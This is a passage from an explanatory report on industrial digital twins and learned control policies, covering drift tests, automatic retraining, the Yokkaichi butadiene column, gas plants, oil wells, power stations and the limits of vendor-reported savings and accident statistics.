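PSI = Σ (p_i − q_i)·ln(p_i / q_i),

where q_i is the share of training readings in band i and p_i the share of live readings. Suppose 25%, 50% and 25% of the training readings fall into the low, middle and high bands, but the live shares are 10%, 50% and 40%. The index is 0.14 + 0 + 0.07 = 0.21. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a major shift, so this signal deserves a closer look.

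The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs no bands. For every value x, it compares the share of readings at or below x in the two sets and takes the largest gap:

D = max |F_train(x) − F_live(x)|.

In the example, D is at least 0.15, the gap at the top of the low band. With 1,000 independent readings in each set, chance would produce a gap above 0.06 about 5% of the time. With 100 in each, the 5% threshold rises to 0.19. Plant readings taken a minute apart are far from independent, so the test raises too many alarms unless engineers space the readings out or adjust the threshold.

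Both tests detect changes in the data, which aren't the same as errors in the model. A useful optimiser moves the plant to new operating points, and that alone can trigger an alarm. With the sensor that reads 3 K low, the controlled temperature signal keeps its old distribution, so a test on it doesn't detect the fault.

### Retraining on bad data

If a test raises an alarm because an instrument is faulty, retraining the twin on recent data builds the fault into the model. In the splitter example, the retrained twin predicts 62.7% of the flow in the larger branch, so the residual shrinks and the alarm stops. The faulty readings may also become the reference for later drift tests.

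If engineers retrain a model on data from a faulty meter, testing it on withheld data from the same meter won't expose the error. The retrained model will match those data better than the old model, even if the old one describes the pipe correctly. Engineers therefore need independent evidence, such as a laboratory sample or a reading from a second instrument, before they retrain. They should also keep the previous model and a set of trusted older data so they can reverse a bad update.

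Someone can also corrupt the data on purpose. False readings can distort the optimiser's decisions immediately, and false training data can affect them long afterwards. Statistical checks may not be enough, because an attacker who controls several signals can keep them consistent with one another. CISA recommends that staff learn to check an AI system's output against alternative sensors, which also helps with ordinary faults.

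### Liveline's automatic retraining

The most detailed account of automatic retraining in live production comes from the US company Liveline Technologies. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (Gu, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that car-parts factories have used since 2023 to process polymers. The system manages more than 200 pairs of models on 10 production lines. Each pair consists of a digital twin for one product on one line and a control policy trained on that twin by reinforcement learning (RL).

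A program compares each pair's incoming sensor data with the training data once a week, using the PSI and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests. It starts retraining if performance has fallen, the equipment has changed or enough new data have accumulated. Each product averages 3.2 retraining cycles a quarter. Falling performance triggers 32% of them, and changes to equipment or the process trigger the other 68%.

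In each cycle, the software trains several versions of the twin and tests them on withheld production runs. If the best version passes, the software trains several policies on it and tests those too. If it fails, the software selects new data and tries once more, then defaults to PID control if that also fails. Overall, 78% of retrained models pass. The test rejects the other 22%, but the pass rate does not show how many of the accepted models were right.

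This cycle has five safeguards. The software isolates and resends failed messages, about 2% of the total. It rejects 8–12% of data packages as unsuitable. It scores policies partly on how closely they follow existing practice. It deploys a new model only if that model beats the current one and meets fixed thresholds. A PID controller also runs in parallel and takes over if the policy is unavailable, if it outputs a set-point outside the permitted range, or if a person overrides it.

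The data check requires that there are at least 1,000 samples, that they overlap suitably with the product's specification limits, and that at least 20% of them remain after outliers are removed. Data from a sensor with a small, constant bias could meet all three requirements.

Gu and colleagues measure stability with the process capability index,

C_pk = min[(U − μ)/3σ, (μ − L)/3σ],

where U and L are a product's upper and lower limits, μ is its average and σ its standard deviation. A higher value means that the output stays further from its limits relative to its variation. The average was 2.63 without control, 3.05 with a tuned PID controller and between 3.37 and 3.81 with the learned policies. The policies therefore did 28–45% better than no control and 10–25% better than PID.

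The comparison with no control is weak because Liveline's own twin simulated the baseline from the recorded set-points. On average, the twins predicted the direction of a change correctly 78% of the time. An average C_pk of 2.63 also puts the nearer limit almost eight standard deviations from the mean, so a higher figure needn't mean many fewer faulty parts, although individual outputs could be much closer to their limits. The improvement over PID is more useful because the factories would otherwise use PID.

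A penalty for set-points that differ from past practice carries half the weight in a policy's score. When the company removed this penalty at one factory for six months, operators overrode 23% of the policies, even though those policies had met every accuracy and stability threshold. The sample was only 15 policies, and 23% doesn't match a whole number of them, since three would be 20% and four would be 27%. Gu and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The penalty probably makes policies easier to accept, but it also discourages any improvement that requires a large departure from past practice.

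All five authors work for Liveline, which funded the study. The figures come from the company's internal dashboards and had no outside audit. The authors report no safety incidents attributed to the learned control.

### Texas City and Buncefield

Two accidents in 2005 show how dangerous a plausible but false level reading can be. The official investigations did not attribute either accident to a digital twin or an optimiser.

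On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. While restarting a unit, staff had pumped liquid into a 52-metre distillation tower for hours with the outlet valve closed. The tower's level transmitter covered only about 1.5 metres near the bottom. It measured the buoyancy of a submerged body, so its reading depended on the liquid's density. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) found that the transmitter's calibration didn't suit the hot liquid in the tower. Nobody had updated the transmitter's data sheet since 1975, when the tower was part of a different process.

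Once liquid covered the transmitter completely, a further rise in level couldn't change the reading, but a fall in the liquid's density could lower it. The flooded instrument would have read 100% at a specific gravity of 0.705. Hot liquid at the bottom of the tower had a specific gravity of about 0.55, which gives a reading of 0.55/0.705 = 78%. As the tower warmed up, the reading fell from 97% to 78%, while the real level rose to 48 metres. The control-room operator expected the level to drop during heating, so the false trend looked normal.

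Other instruments failed too. A separate high-level alarm never sounded, and the sight glass was too dirty to read. A flow meter showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving the tower when little or nothing was leaving. But 20,000 barrels a day were going in, so even by the false reading the tower was gaining about 660 barrels an hour. The startup procedure didn't call for this calculation, and the screen that showed the outflow didn't show the inflow. A twin with a mass balance could have exposed the contradiction if it had received both flows, but someone would still have had to act on its alarm.

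A model trained only on the unit's history might have missed the dangerous condition, because the records would have made it look routine. The liquid rose above the transmitter's range in 15 of the 19 startups since April 2000. The transmitter was not the only cause. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board blamed "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels of the BP Corporation".

The second accident happened on 11 December at the Buncefield oil depot north of London. Petrol was flowing into a tank when its level gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m. The displayed level stopped changing while the tank kept filling, and by 5:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded just after 6 a.m., injuring over 40 people. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, according to *Buncefield*, a report by the Competent Authority, which is made up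 of British safety and environmental regulators. The gauge tracked the surface mechanically, using a float-like body on a wire. The European Commission notes that worn gears or a badly wound wire can make such gauges unreliable.

The tank had three high-level alarms, but all three used the reading from the stuck gauge, so none of them could sound. A separate switch should have stopped the flow automatically, but it didn't work because the installers hadn't fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. They thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering.

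Later versions of the gauging software could compare the level with the filling data and raise an alarm if the two disagreed. For part of the night, the pipeline delivered 550 cubic metres an hour, which should have filled about 9% of the tank's capacity every hour unless petrol was also leaving. But the supervisors had no direct access to that pipeline's flow rate and didn't know that it rose to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. A digital twin would also have needed the flow data to make the comparison.

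### The incident record

Very few public reports document harm caused by twins or optimisers in live plants. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before staff notice them, but its guidance lists risks rather than accidents, and its worked example is fictional. The closest event to an incident in the Liveline study occurred in an early deployment, when a policy's set-points went outside the range operators were comfortable with. PID control took over, and production continued.

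Such a record is likely to have gaps, because a drifting optimiser will often waste energy or product without causing an accident, and those losses rarely bring in an outside investigator. Companies can overlook even clear warnings about conventional equipment. BP didn't investigate any of the 18 earlier startups at Texas City, although pressure had probably opened the relief valves in two of them. At Buncefield, staff didn't log the gauge's faults consistently, and the operations manager didn't know how often it had stuck. Without reliable counts of failures and of hours in closed loop, nobody can calculate an accident rate for these systems.

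## Chemical and gas plants: handover in stages and reported results

The best-documented handover of a chemical process to a learned policy took place on one distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. Yokogawa's FKDPP algorithm ran the column for 35 days in early 2022, when JSR owned it. ENEOS Materials, which makes synthetic rubber, took over the business that April and still uses the algorithm. Its staff have described how they introduced the algorithm and how the control room reacted.

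### The butadiene column

The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. This takes a lot of heat, some of it waste heat from upstream units and the rest from steam. To save steam, the column should use as much waste heat as possible. But the liquid level must stay close to its target, because fluctuations can spoil the product, and any change in heating alters how fast the liquid boils away.

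Two valves regulate the waste heat. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support, reports that control-room operators adjusted the valves about every 15 minutes to respond to changes in the feed and in the outside temperature, which rain or snow could change suddenly.

Model predictive control (MPC) can balance holding a level against the cost of steam, which a PID controller can't do, so MPC's failure here is more surprising. The plant had tried both MPC and rule-based automation without success, according to *From Automation to Autonomy*, a set of Yokogawa slides (Chai, 2026). Yokogawa's general explanation is that advanced control handles rapid vaporisation and large changes in feed composition poorly. A linear model would predict poorly if the same valve movement had different effects in different conditions.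 Neither company has explained how engineers set up the earlier attempts, so it's hard to judge whether a better MPC controller would have worked.

ENEOS picked the column because of this history. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager in its production technology department, said the company didn't want to replace PID or advanced control where they already worked well.

### From simulator to closed loop

The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Engineers built a dynamic simulator of the column from design information and plant data, and FKDPP used reinforcement learning (RL) on the simulator to learn a control policy.

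According to Yokogawa, engineers then checked the policy against old operating data, looking at whether its control was stable and what it did in situations where problems had occurred. If they couldn't explain its behaviour, or the energy saving was unclear, they went back to training. This check is limited because old data only record the results of actions that were actually taken. If the policy would have opened a valve at 10:00 but the person on duty left it closed, the later records can't show whether opening it would have worked.

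For six months, the policy ran in advisory mode. It calculated valve settings from live data, and control-room operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system (DCS). The engineers checked that the column stayed stable, that the product met its specification and that experienced operators were satisfied with the policy's instructions. Errors that the policy had learned from the simulator could now show up, because the real column was responding to its choices.

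But people could reject the settings that looked worst, so the six months didn't test what would happen if the software carried out every setting. In Yokogawa's customer story *"A world's first" is now routine*, an ENEOS employee says that a person can't operate two valves at once, but the AI can. In closed loop, the policy could therefore make combinations of moves that nobody had tried.

In the last stage, the policy wrote valve positions directly to the DCS, within rule-based limits. According to Sakura, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and control-room operators could switch the AI off and return to conventional control. The companies had also planned what to do if it malfunctioned. Yokogawa built and maintained the AI, while JSR, which would have suffered the consequences of an accident, evaluated its safety.

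### Thirty-five days, then four years

The closed-loop run lasted 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. According to ENEOS, nobody took over manually and the column made no off-specification product. Based on its own survey, Yokogawa called the run the first in the world in which AI directly changed valve positions in a chemical plant.

The policy moved the valves in ways the staff hadn't thought of, and control-room operators phoned a member of the production team several times to ask whether they could stop it, although they were able to do so themselves. The 35 days without a takeover may therefore be partly due to the answers they received, which neither company has published. The production team, by contrast, recalled having "no worries at all", because they could always go back to normal control.

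After a maintenance shutdown, the AI ran the column again for most of a year, while outside temperatures varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the column used 40% less steam than under manual control, and ENEOS formally adopted the AI that March. By the time Sakura spoke at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference, the AI had been in routine use for more than four years with no model-related problems. It keeps the level within 5% of the target, and staff would like to narrow that to about 2%.

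The companies' accounts differ on whether the model needed changing. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model had stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown, and Chai's slides also list zero model changes. But the customer story describes a new, more stable version that went into use in April 2022, after a shutdown. The accounts may refer to different shutdowns or use different definitions of "the same model." Whether the model needs changing affects the cost of upkeep. Liveline, for comparison, retrains the models for each of its products about three times a quarter.

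### What the 40% refers to

Yokogawa explains in a footnote to the 2023 announcement that the 40% is relative to the steam the column previously needed to maintain its liquid level. That may be only part of the column's total steam use. If the column used 10 tonnes of steam an hour, and 4 of those held the level, a 40% cut would save 1.6 tonnes an hour, or 16% of the total. Yokogawa doesn't give the actual quantities or the dates of the baseline period, or say whether it allowed for changes in feed, weather and output.

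The AI was compared with manual control, so the result doesn't show that it would beat a good automatic controller. Chai recommends FKDPP for processes that people still run by hand or that advanced control can't fully handle, which likely have the most room for improvement. A unit with a well-tuned MPC controller would probably gain less. Some of the saving might also be possible without AI. ENEOS staff say they learn from the policy's unexpected moves, and if a few of those moves account for most of the saving, engineers could turn them into ordinary control rules.

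Even so, the evidence that the saving is real is fairly good. A 40% difference over most of a year is unlikely to be due to chance. ENEOS also pays for the steam and can switch the AI off, so it has little reason to keep a system that saves nothing. The main weakness is that no independent source has confirmed the figure. Yokogawa published the announcements, the customer story and the slides, and it sponsored the coverage of Sakura's talk.

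A plant could measure the effect more cleanly by alternating between AI and manual control, week by week in random order. If weekly steam use has a standard deviation of 10% and the weeks are independent, four weeks of each would give a difference with a standard error of

10% × √(2/4) ≈ 7%.

A 40% saving would stand out clearly, but the plant would need about 16 weeks of each to detect a 10% saving, which would bring the standard error down to 3.5%.

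### Acid gas removal at Fadhili

Savings of about that smaller size come from Fadhili, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia owned by the oil company Aramco. Raw natural gas can contain carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide, which is toxic and corrosive. An acid gas removal unit typically washes both out with a solution of amines, chemicals that bind acid gases when cool and release them when heated. Pumps circulate the solution between an absorber, where it picks up the gases, and a regenerator, where steam drives them off. Circulating too much amine wastes steam and power, while too little leaves hydrogen sulphide in the product gas.

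In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced autonomous control of the core process in this unit. Several FKDPP agents control it directly, and the companies introduced them section by section in three phases. As at Yokkaichi, the agents trained on a simulator, and Yokogawa evaluated them before connecting them to the plant's control system and existing safety functions. Yokogawa doesn't mention a period in which people entered the agents' values by hand. It describes the agents as coordinated but doesn't explain how, even though agents that share the same amine could easily work against one another.

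Initially, amine and steam use fell by 10–15% and power use by around 5%, while the process became more stable and needed much less manual intervention. These figures are physically consistent, since a plant that circulates less amine has less liquid to heat and pump. But "amine use" could also mean the fresh amine that replaces losses, and the percentages could refer to the unit or to the whole plant.

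Yokogawa also doesn't report a baseline, the length of the trial or any measurements of the treated gas. A plant can save steam by letting slightly more hydrogen sulphide through while staying within its specification. That may be sensible, but it leaves a smaller margin for a sudden rise in the feed. Without the gas measurements, outsiders can't tell how much of the saving came from better control and how much from a smaller margin.

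Both Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* and Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025) repeat the announcement's figures, so they don't add independent evidence. An outside panel of engineers chose FKDPP for a Vaaler Award for innovation in November 2025 (Yokogawa, 2025), but the award doesn't supply the missing measurements. A detailed evaluation was still under way when Yokogawa announced the results, and neither company appears to have published it in the 13 months since.

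Accounts of Aramco's wider programme leave some doubt about how much its AI does alone. MEED's *Industrial AI drives a new era of value realisation* (2026) describes agents that act autonomously within guardrails, including a requirement that a human stay in the loop. That could mean either advisory mode or a supervised closed loop. Yokogawa's description of Fadhili is closer to a supervised closed loop.

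### Borouge and Honeywell

The AI's role at Borouge, a petrochemical company in Abu Dhabi, is even harder to establish. In January 2026, Borouge announced that it had completed a proof of concept for "AI-powered autonomous operations" with the automation company Honeywell, in live production at its Ruwais site. In June, Honeywell (2026) introduced the product, Experion Cognition, which is designed to detect abnormal situations early and help resolve them for the control-room operator, through both recommendations and automated decisions.

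Neither company has said how long the Ruwais trial lasted or which units, set-points or valves the software controlled, if any. The word "live" doesn't show that the software wrote anything to the equipment, because an advisory tool can also run on live data from a working plant. Until the companies publish more, the project can't count as evidence about closed-loop control.

The most specific result in Honeywell's announcement is that the platform made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarms in several pilots. ChemXplore's *Honeywell launches AI-powered Experion Operations Assistant* (2026) attributes the same figure to pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies. Those companies tested the Operations Assistant, a part of the platform that advises control-room operators, so the figure probably doesn't describe Borouge.

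Borouge's figures are projections. Borouge wrote in its announcement, carried by Zawya, that the results "indicate the potential" to raise efficiency by up to 20%, reduce downtime by 20% and lower operating costs by up to 15%. Energy Connects' *Borouge completes AI proof of concept in Ruwais* left out "potential" and described the results as indicating an efficiency gain of up to 20%, so readers could easily mistake the forecast for a measurement.

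A trial of a few months could hardly have measured the reduction in downtime. Suppose a plant has five unplanned stops a year and the AI prevents one of them. If stops occur at random, the difference between the two yearly rates, measured over T years before and T years after, has a standard error of

√((5 + 4)/T) = 3/√T.

The plant would need 36 years of records with the AI and another 36 without it for the real difference of one stop a year to equal two standard errors. Pooling data from many similar plants would shorten the wait, which a single proof of concept can't do.

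Borouge also arranged a separate proof of concept with Yokogawa at the same site. Borouge (2025) described software that would identify patterns and predict anomalies to allow faster corrective action, which suggests that it would predict problems more than control the plant. The company promised this project would deliver the "petrochemical industry's first AI-driven control room", and later used the same phrase for its work with Honeywell.

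Borouge's financial figures cover many projects and don't isolate the value of the control-room software. The company aimed to gain $575 million in value from its AI and digital programme in 2025 and had counted $307 million by the middle of that year. TradeArabia's *Borouge targets $100m in AI-driven value generation by 2027* (2026) reports a newer target for the wider group, Borouge International.

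### Failed projects

The failed attempts to automate the Yokkaichi column became public as background to FKDPP's later success. If FKDPP had failed too, neither company would have had much reason to publicise any of the attempts, because vendors want to sell their systems and operating companies rarely gain from announcing that a control project didn't work.

Chai cites a 2023 survey by the consulting firm BCG in which 68% of manufacturers had started to implement AI but only 16% had fully met their objectives. If both percentages refer to all the companies surveyed, fewer than a quarter of those that had started had fully met their objectives. The survey covers every use of AI in manufacturing, and a project that misses its target may still be useful. Chai also describes an unnamed mining company with about 100 advanced controllers and ten real-time optimisers. He says its problems included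 lost capacity and yield from poorly performing controllers, but doesn't say how many controllers were affected or how much the company lost.

When only successes are published, the average published saving is too high, even if every company reports its result honestly. Suppose 20 plants install the same software, the true saving is 5% at each of them, and short trials measure it with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, the highest of the 20 results will be about 14%. If the vendor publishes only that one, readers will expect nearly three times the true saving. The same effect leads an optimiser to overestimate the profit of the operating point it picks.

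More plants may soon be able to supply data. *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces that Yokogawa has built AI functions, including support for AI control, into its standard control system, on sale since 19 November 2026. For now, Liveline's study of its car-parts factories gives more detail about failures than any of these chemical and gas projects.

### Efficiency gains and rare accidents

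A column produces evidence about its steam use every hour, so a year of operation can establish a large saving. Serious accidents are so rare that years can pass without one, even if the control system is dangerous. If problems occur independently at an average rate of λ a year, the probability of seeing none in T years is

e^(−λT).

This falls to 5% when λ is about 3/T, or 0.75 a year for the four years at Yokkaichi. A policy that caused a problem every 16 months on average would therefore have about a 5% chance of running for four years without one. To show with the same confidence that a system causes fewer than one serious accident in 10,000 years, a company would need 30,000 years of operation without one. With a hundred similar columns, that would take 300 years.

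The calculation also assumes that future conditions resemble past ones. The four years at Yokkaichi included hot and cold weather, changes in feed and regular shutdowns. They may not have included a sudden loss of waste heat, a stuck valve or the kind of level sensor error that would make the policy act wrongly.

Even a very long record would describe the whole plant, not the policy alone. If the AI requested a dangerous valve position once a year and the rule-based limits blocked it every time, the record would show no accidents. A company that copied the AI but used weaker limits could still have one.

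Operating companies could provide evidence sooner by publishing counts of smaller events: how often a limit changed the AI's request, an interlock acted or a person took over, along with the hours the AI was in control. ENEOS reported that nobody took over during the 35 days, but the companies have released no other such counts for Yokkaichi, Fadhili or Ruwais.

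## Oil wells, power stations and grids

Many oil wells have no instrument that accurately measures how much oil they produce, unlike the column at Yokkaichi, where a sensor reports the liquid level continuously. A well brings up a mixture of oil, gas and water, which is difficult to meter. Companies usually send the output of one well at a time through a test separator, a vessel that splits the mixture so that ordinary meters can measure each part. *Multi-task learning for virtual flow metering* (2021) explains that these well tests are accurate but take several hours each, and that many wells share a separator. *Multi-task and few-shot learning in virtual flow metering* (2023) gives 7 to 60 days as the typical interval between tests. *Passive learning to address nonstationarity in virtual flow metering applications* (2022) found gaps ranging from less than a day to more than a year on ten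 wells at Edvard Grieg, a field in the Norwegian North Sea.

Fields also react slowly. A well may take days to settle after a change, while the pressure in the reservoir falls over months and years. Wells often share a pipeline, so opening one can raise the pressure in the pipe and reduce the flow from the others. Many sites are remote, so changing a set-point by hand can mean sending someone there.

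### Virtual flow meters

A virtual flow meter is a soft sensor that infers a well's output from pressures and temperatures. On a well-instrumented well, sensors measure both on each side of the choke, the adjustable valve that restricts the flow, according to *Bayesian Neural Networks for Virtual Flow Metering* (2021). For a liquid of constant density, the flow through a fixed opening is roughly

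q = k·√Δp,

where Δp is the pressure drop across the choke and k depends on the opening and the fluid. Suppose a well test measures 500 barrels a day at a pressure drop of 25 bar. Then k = 500/5 = 100, and if the drop later falls to 16 bar, the virtual meter estimates 400 barrels a day. But if sand has worn the choke and raised k to 110, the true flow is 440. The estimate stays 9% too low until another test corrects it.

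Gas complicates the equations because it expands as the pressure falls. Most commercial virtual meters therefore use simulators that model the fluids, heat and pressure losses, as *Flow Fusion, Exploiting Measurement Redundancy for Smarter Allocation* describes. Calibrating them requires fluid samples and specialists. Models that learn from production data are cheaper to maintain, but the wells with the fewest instruments need virtual meters most and supply the least data. Training a single model on many wells can help the poorly measured ones. *Developing a Hybrid Data-Driven, Mechanistic Virtual Flow Meter* (2020) instead combines physics and data in a grey-box model of a choke at the Edvard Grieg field.

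The water content can also change between tests. If the last test measured 30% water, the twin counts 400 barrels of liquid as 280 barrels of oil. If the water content has since risen to 40%, the well produces only 240 barrels of oil. The optimiser in *Deep-learning-based Early Fixing for Gas-lifted Oil Production Optimization* (2023) treats each well's gas and water content as fixed and runs again when new test results arrive.

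A company can fit a physical multiphase meter to each well to measure the mixture of oil, gas and water continuously. These meters are expensive, their readings drift, and they need regular calibration. They are usually less accurate than a well test, and repairing one can require work on the well itself.

### Sharing lift gas between two wells

When reservoir pressure is too low to push enough oil to the surface, companies often inject gas near the bottom of the well. The gas makes the fluid in the well lighter, which lowers the pressure at the bottom and lets more oil flow in from the reservoir. Beyond a certain injection rate, friction from the extra gas outweighs this benefit and output falls.

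The compressors can supply only so much gas, so wells have to share it. Suppose two wells produce

q₁ = 400 + 60√g₁ and q₂ = 300 + 80√g₂

barrels a day, where g₁ and g₂ are their shares of 100 units of gas. These simple curves leave out the decline at high gas rates. As *Persistently Exciting Online Feedback Optimization Controller with Minimal Perturbations* (2025) notes, when gas is scarce the best split is the one where moving gas between wells gains nothing. One more unit of gas must therefore add the same amount of oil in either well:

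30/√g₁ = 40/√g₂.

This gives g₁/g₂ = 9/16, so the first well gets 36 units and the second 64. Together they produce 760 + 940 = 1,700 barrels a day.

Now suppose the twin swaps the two responses, using 80 for the first well and 60 for the second. The optimiser gives 64 units to the first well and 36 to the second, and real output falls to 880 + 780 = 1,660. An even split, which needs no model, would produce about 1,690.

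The field's total output may not expose the mistake. If the wells had always received 50 units each, the swapped twin would have predicted the total correctly every day, because swapping the 60 and the 80 doesn't change the sum. After the new split, the twin still predicts 1,700, but the field produces 1,660. The gap shows something is wrong, but engineers need to test the wells separately to find out what.

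### Lift gas and pumps in the field

*A Machine-Learning-Based Gas Lift Optimization Workflow for Unconventional Fields* (Miao, Vendetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an advisory system at ExxonMobil's wells in the Bakken, a shale formation in the northern United States. The wells have no pressure gauges at the bottom, and the compressors can handle only one or two changes of gas rate a week. An adjustment can cause a compressor fault and the loss of several days of production from a whole group of wells.

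Once a week, a machine-learning model predicts each well's output from the well's last three weeks of data, fixed properties such as its depth, and the gas rate for the coming week. The software varies the gas rate in the model to plot each well's output against its gas rate, then looks for the division of gas among the wells that produces the most within each compressor's limits. Engineers see the result on a dashboard and decide whether the gain is worth the risk of adjusting the compressor. The software retrains the model monthly and keeps the new version only if it predicts better on data that neither version has seen.

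ExxonMobil has applied the system to more than 200 wells and adjusted over 50 of them at least once, with an average gain of about 7%. If those 50 are of typical size and the others didn't change, the gain across all 200 is about 1.75%. Miao and colleagues report no comparison with similar wells that kept their old gas rates. The model's predictions depend mostly on past production, and it was trained on ordinary records, without deliberate tests of the gas rate. Accurate forecasts are therefore weak evidence that it correctly predicts the effect of more gas.

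In the Permian Basin, ExxonMobil runs such tests automatically. JPT's *Unsung Hero*, an article in the Society of Petroleum Engineers' magazine, describes software that varies a well's gas rate, fits a curve to the response, writes a new set-point and later repeats the process. The software covers more than 1,300 wells. In the first three months of the trial, staff approved each change and output rose by 1.87% on average. In the next three, most changes went through automatically and the average gain was about 2.2%. Faster action may explain part of the difference, but repeated tests also bring wells closer to their best rates. Both gains are smaller than the 2.4% loss from the swapped twin in the example, so a poor model could easily cancel the benefit.

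Vital Energy, another Permian company, took similar steps with electric submersible pumps, which sit inside the well and push the liquid up. It trained a neural network on data from 193 wells and had staff review its recommended set-points, first on about 60 wells and later on more than 200. Output rose by 2–4% the day after a change. Such a short measurement can overstate the benefit, because faster pumping may partly bring forward oil that the well would have produced later. Vital then let the software write set-points directly on nine wells. The six wells that used this mode the most produced over 3% more oil than forecast, but that figure depends on the forecast's accuracy and excludes the other three wells.

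ExxonMobil is extending closed-loop pump control to all its Permian wells. One of its chief engineers said in JPT's *Maximizing Every Barrel* that the system makes about 20 checks, including whether the separators and other surface equipment can handle the flow.

A closed loop doesn't always need a twin. *Closed-loop optimization improves Permian gas lift*, by Ogden-Swift and Oram, describes an optimiser that makes small changes to the gas rate and learns from the results, without a process model. Engineers first allowed only small changes within narrow limits, then relaxed both restrictions as they gained confidence. The software pauses if a compressor trips or a flow controller is in the wrong mode. On five wells, it cut lift gas from 4.7 to 2.64 million cubic feet a day, or 44%. Ogden-Swift and Oram work for the vendor and give no figures for oil production. A saving this large also suggests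 the wells had been receiving far too much gas.

A model's estimate can control a valve. In *Using Autonomous Control to Stabilize Well Performance without the Downhole Pressure Gauge*, the oilfield services company Weatherford describes a 60-day trial in which its software calculated the pressure at the bottom of a well and adjusted the choke valve to keep the calculated value in range. The calculation can drift from the true pressure without anyone noticing, as a sensor reading can in any control loop.

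Remote wells also need control that keeps working when the connection is lost. In trials by the services company SLB, described in JPT, on-site devices automatically opened and closed wells in the Haynesville shale for weeks without a link to the cloud.

### Which company systems act

ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, has systems of both kinds. RoboWell automatically adjusts gas-lifted wells within set operating conditions. ADNOC introduced it at the onshore North East Bab field, according to World Oil's *Halliburton, AIQ, ADNOC launch AI-enabled autonomous well control solution to maximize production* (2023). JPT's *ADNOC Deploys AIQ’s RoboWell for Offshore Operations* reports that ADNOC later extended it to ten wells at the offshore Nasr field and planned to use it on more than 300 elsewhere. The software's developer, AIQ, claims "up to 30% optimization" in gas-lift consumption. This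 is a best case with no stated baseline, so it can't be compared with ExxonMobil's averages.

ADNOC's drilling centre only monitors and advises. Waters reported in *ADNOC and SLB deploy AI platform across ADNOC rig fleet* (August 2026) that it gathers live data from more than 120 rigs and helps engineers spot problems earlier. ADNOC says the centre cuts engineering effort by 30–40% and lets each engineer support two to three times as many rigs. A wrong warning from the centre affects a rig only if someone acts on it, whereas a wrong RoboWell set-point can change a well's flow immediately. A third ADNOC system, AiPSO, covers eight fields. Gulf News' *ADNOC gets new AI platform, inks three robotics deals at ADIPEC 2025* (2025) describes it as a tool engineers use to diagnose and resolve production problems, which suggests an advisory role.

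Aramco's agents at the Fadhili gas plant act directly. It is less clear whether the company's Demulsifier Optimiser does the same or only advises staff. Demulsifiers are chemicals that help separate water from crude oil. According to MEED, the software optimises their dose in real time, but also displays trends on dashboards so that staff can make decisions. An Aramco executive quoted in Waters's *Aramco and AI* said that the company's AI in general "recommends responses".

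In the North Sea, Equinor has used automated production optimisation at the Johan Sverdrup field since its first year. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *More intelligent data use boosts value creation on Johan Sverdrup* credits this kind of automation with steadier output and less work for the control room. Equinor uses the term "digital twin" for a separate product, a virtual copy of the platform that staff consult on tablets. Its *Digital technologies boosted earnings by over two billion NOK* (2020) lists the two separately and doesn't divide the gain between them. Equinor's newer figure of $130 million from AI in 2025 doesn't isolate the value of automatic control either, because it also covers work such as interpreting seismic data. Another Equinor application monitors more than 700 rotating machines through about 24,000 sensors, according to Offshore Engineer's *Equinor’s AI Drive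 Yields $130M in Savings as Digitalization Advances* (2026).

Aker BP's twin of its Yggdrasil development helps people make decisions. DNV's *Aker BP seeks operational success on Yggrasil through an advanced digital twin* reports that the company wants to alternate four weeks with a crew on the largest platform and two weeks without one. BP's twin covers production from the well choke to the export point. *Digital-Twin for Production Monitoring and Optimisation*, by Gomes, Cao and colleagues, presents it as an extension of petroleum engineers' tools. It accounts for processing limits that instruments can't measure directly, such as the oil's vapour pressure.

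### Combustion and turbines

Power stations can measure their output precisely, but the flame is harder to observe. A boiler needs more air than the fuel strictly requires. Too little leaves fuel unburned, while too much carries heat up the chimney. Suppose the percentage of energy lost is

L = 0.05x + 5/x,

where x is the excess air in per cent. The loss is lowest at x = 10, where it equals 1%. At x = 15 it is 1.08%, and at x = 5 it is 1.25%, so an error towards too little air costs about three times as much. It also produces carbon monoxide. Plants therefore run with some spare air, and an optimiser saves fuel by reducing that margin.

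An advisory system at Vistra's Martin Lake coal station in Texas used a neural network to give control-room operators recommendations every 30 minutes. The consulting firm McKinsey, which helped build the system, reported in 2022 that efficiency rose by about 2%. GE's Autonomous Tuning, introduced in 2021 for gas turbines, closes the loop by using a learned model of the turbine to adjust flame temperature and the division of fuel between burners every few seconds. The adjustments have to keep pace with changes in the weather and the fuel, and a person could hardly approve each one.

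### Grid twins and dispatchers

Grid control rooms have used a kind of twin for decades. A program called a state estimator combines a model of the network with live measurements to calculate voltages and flows throughout the grid. The dispatchers who supervise the grid then use the model to test what would happen if a line or power station failed.

The twin's model must include only the lines that are in service. Suppose three identical lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts, share a load of 120 megawatts. If one fails, the other two carry 60 megawatts each. If one line is already out of service but the twin still includes it, the twin will show that the grid can safely lose a line. Losing one would actually put all 120 megawatts on the last line and overload it.

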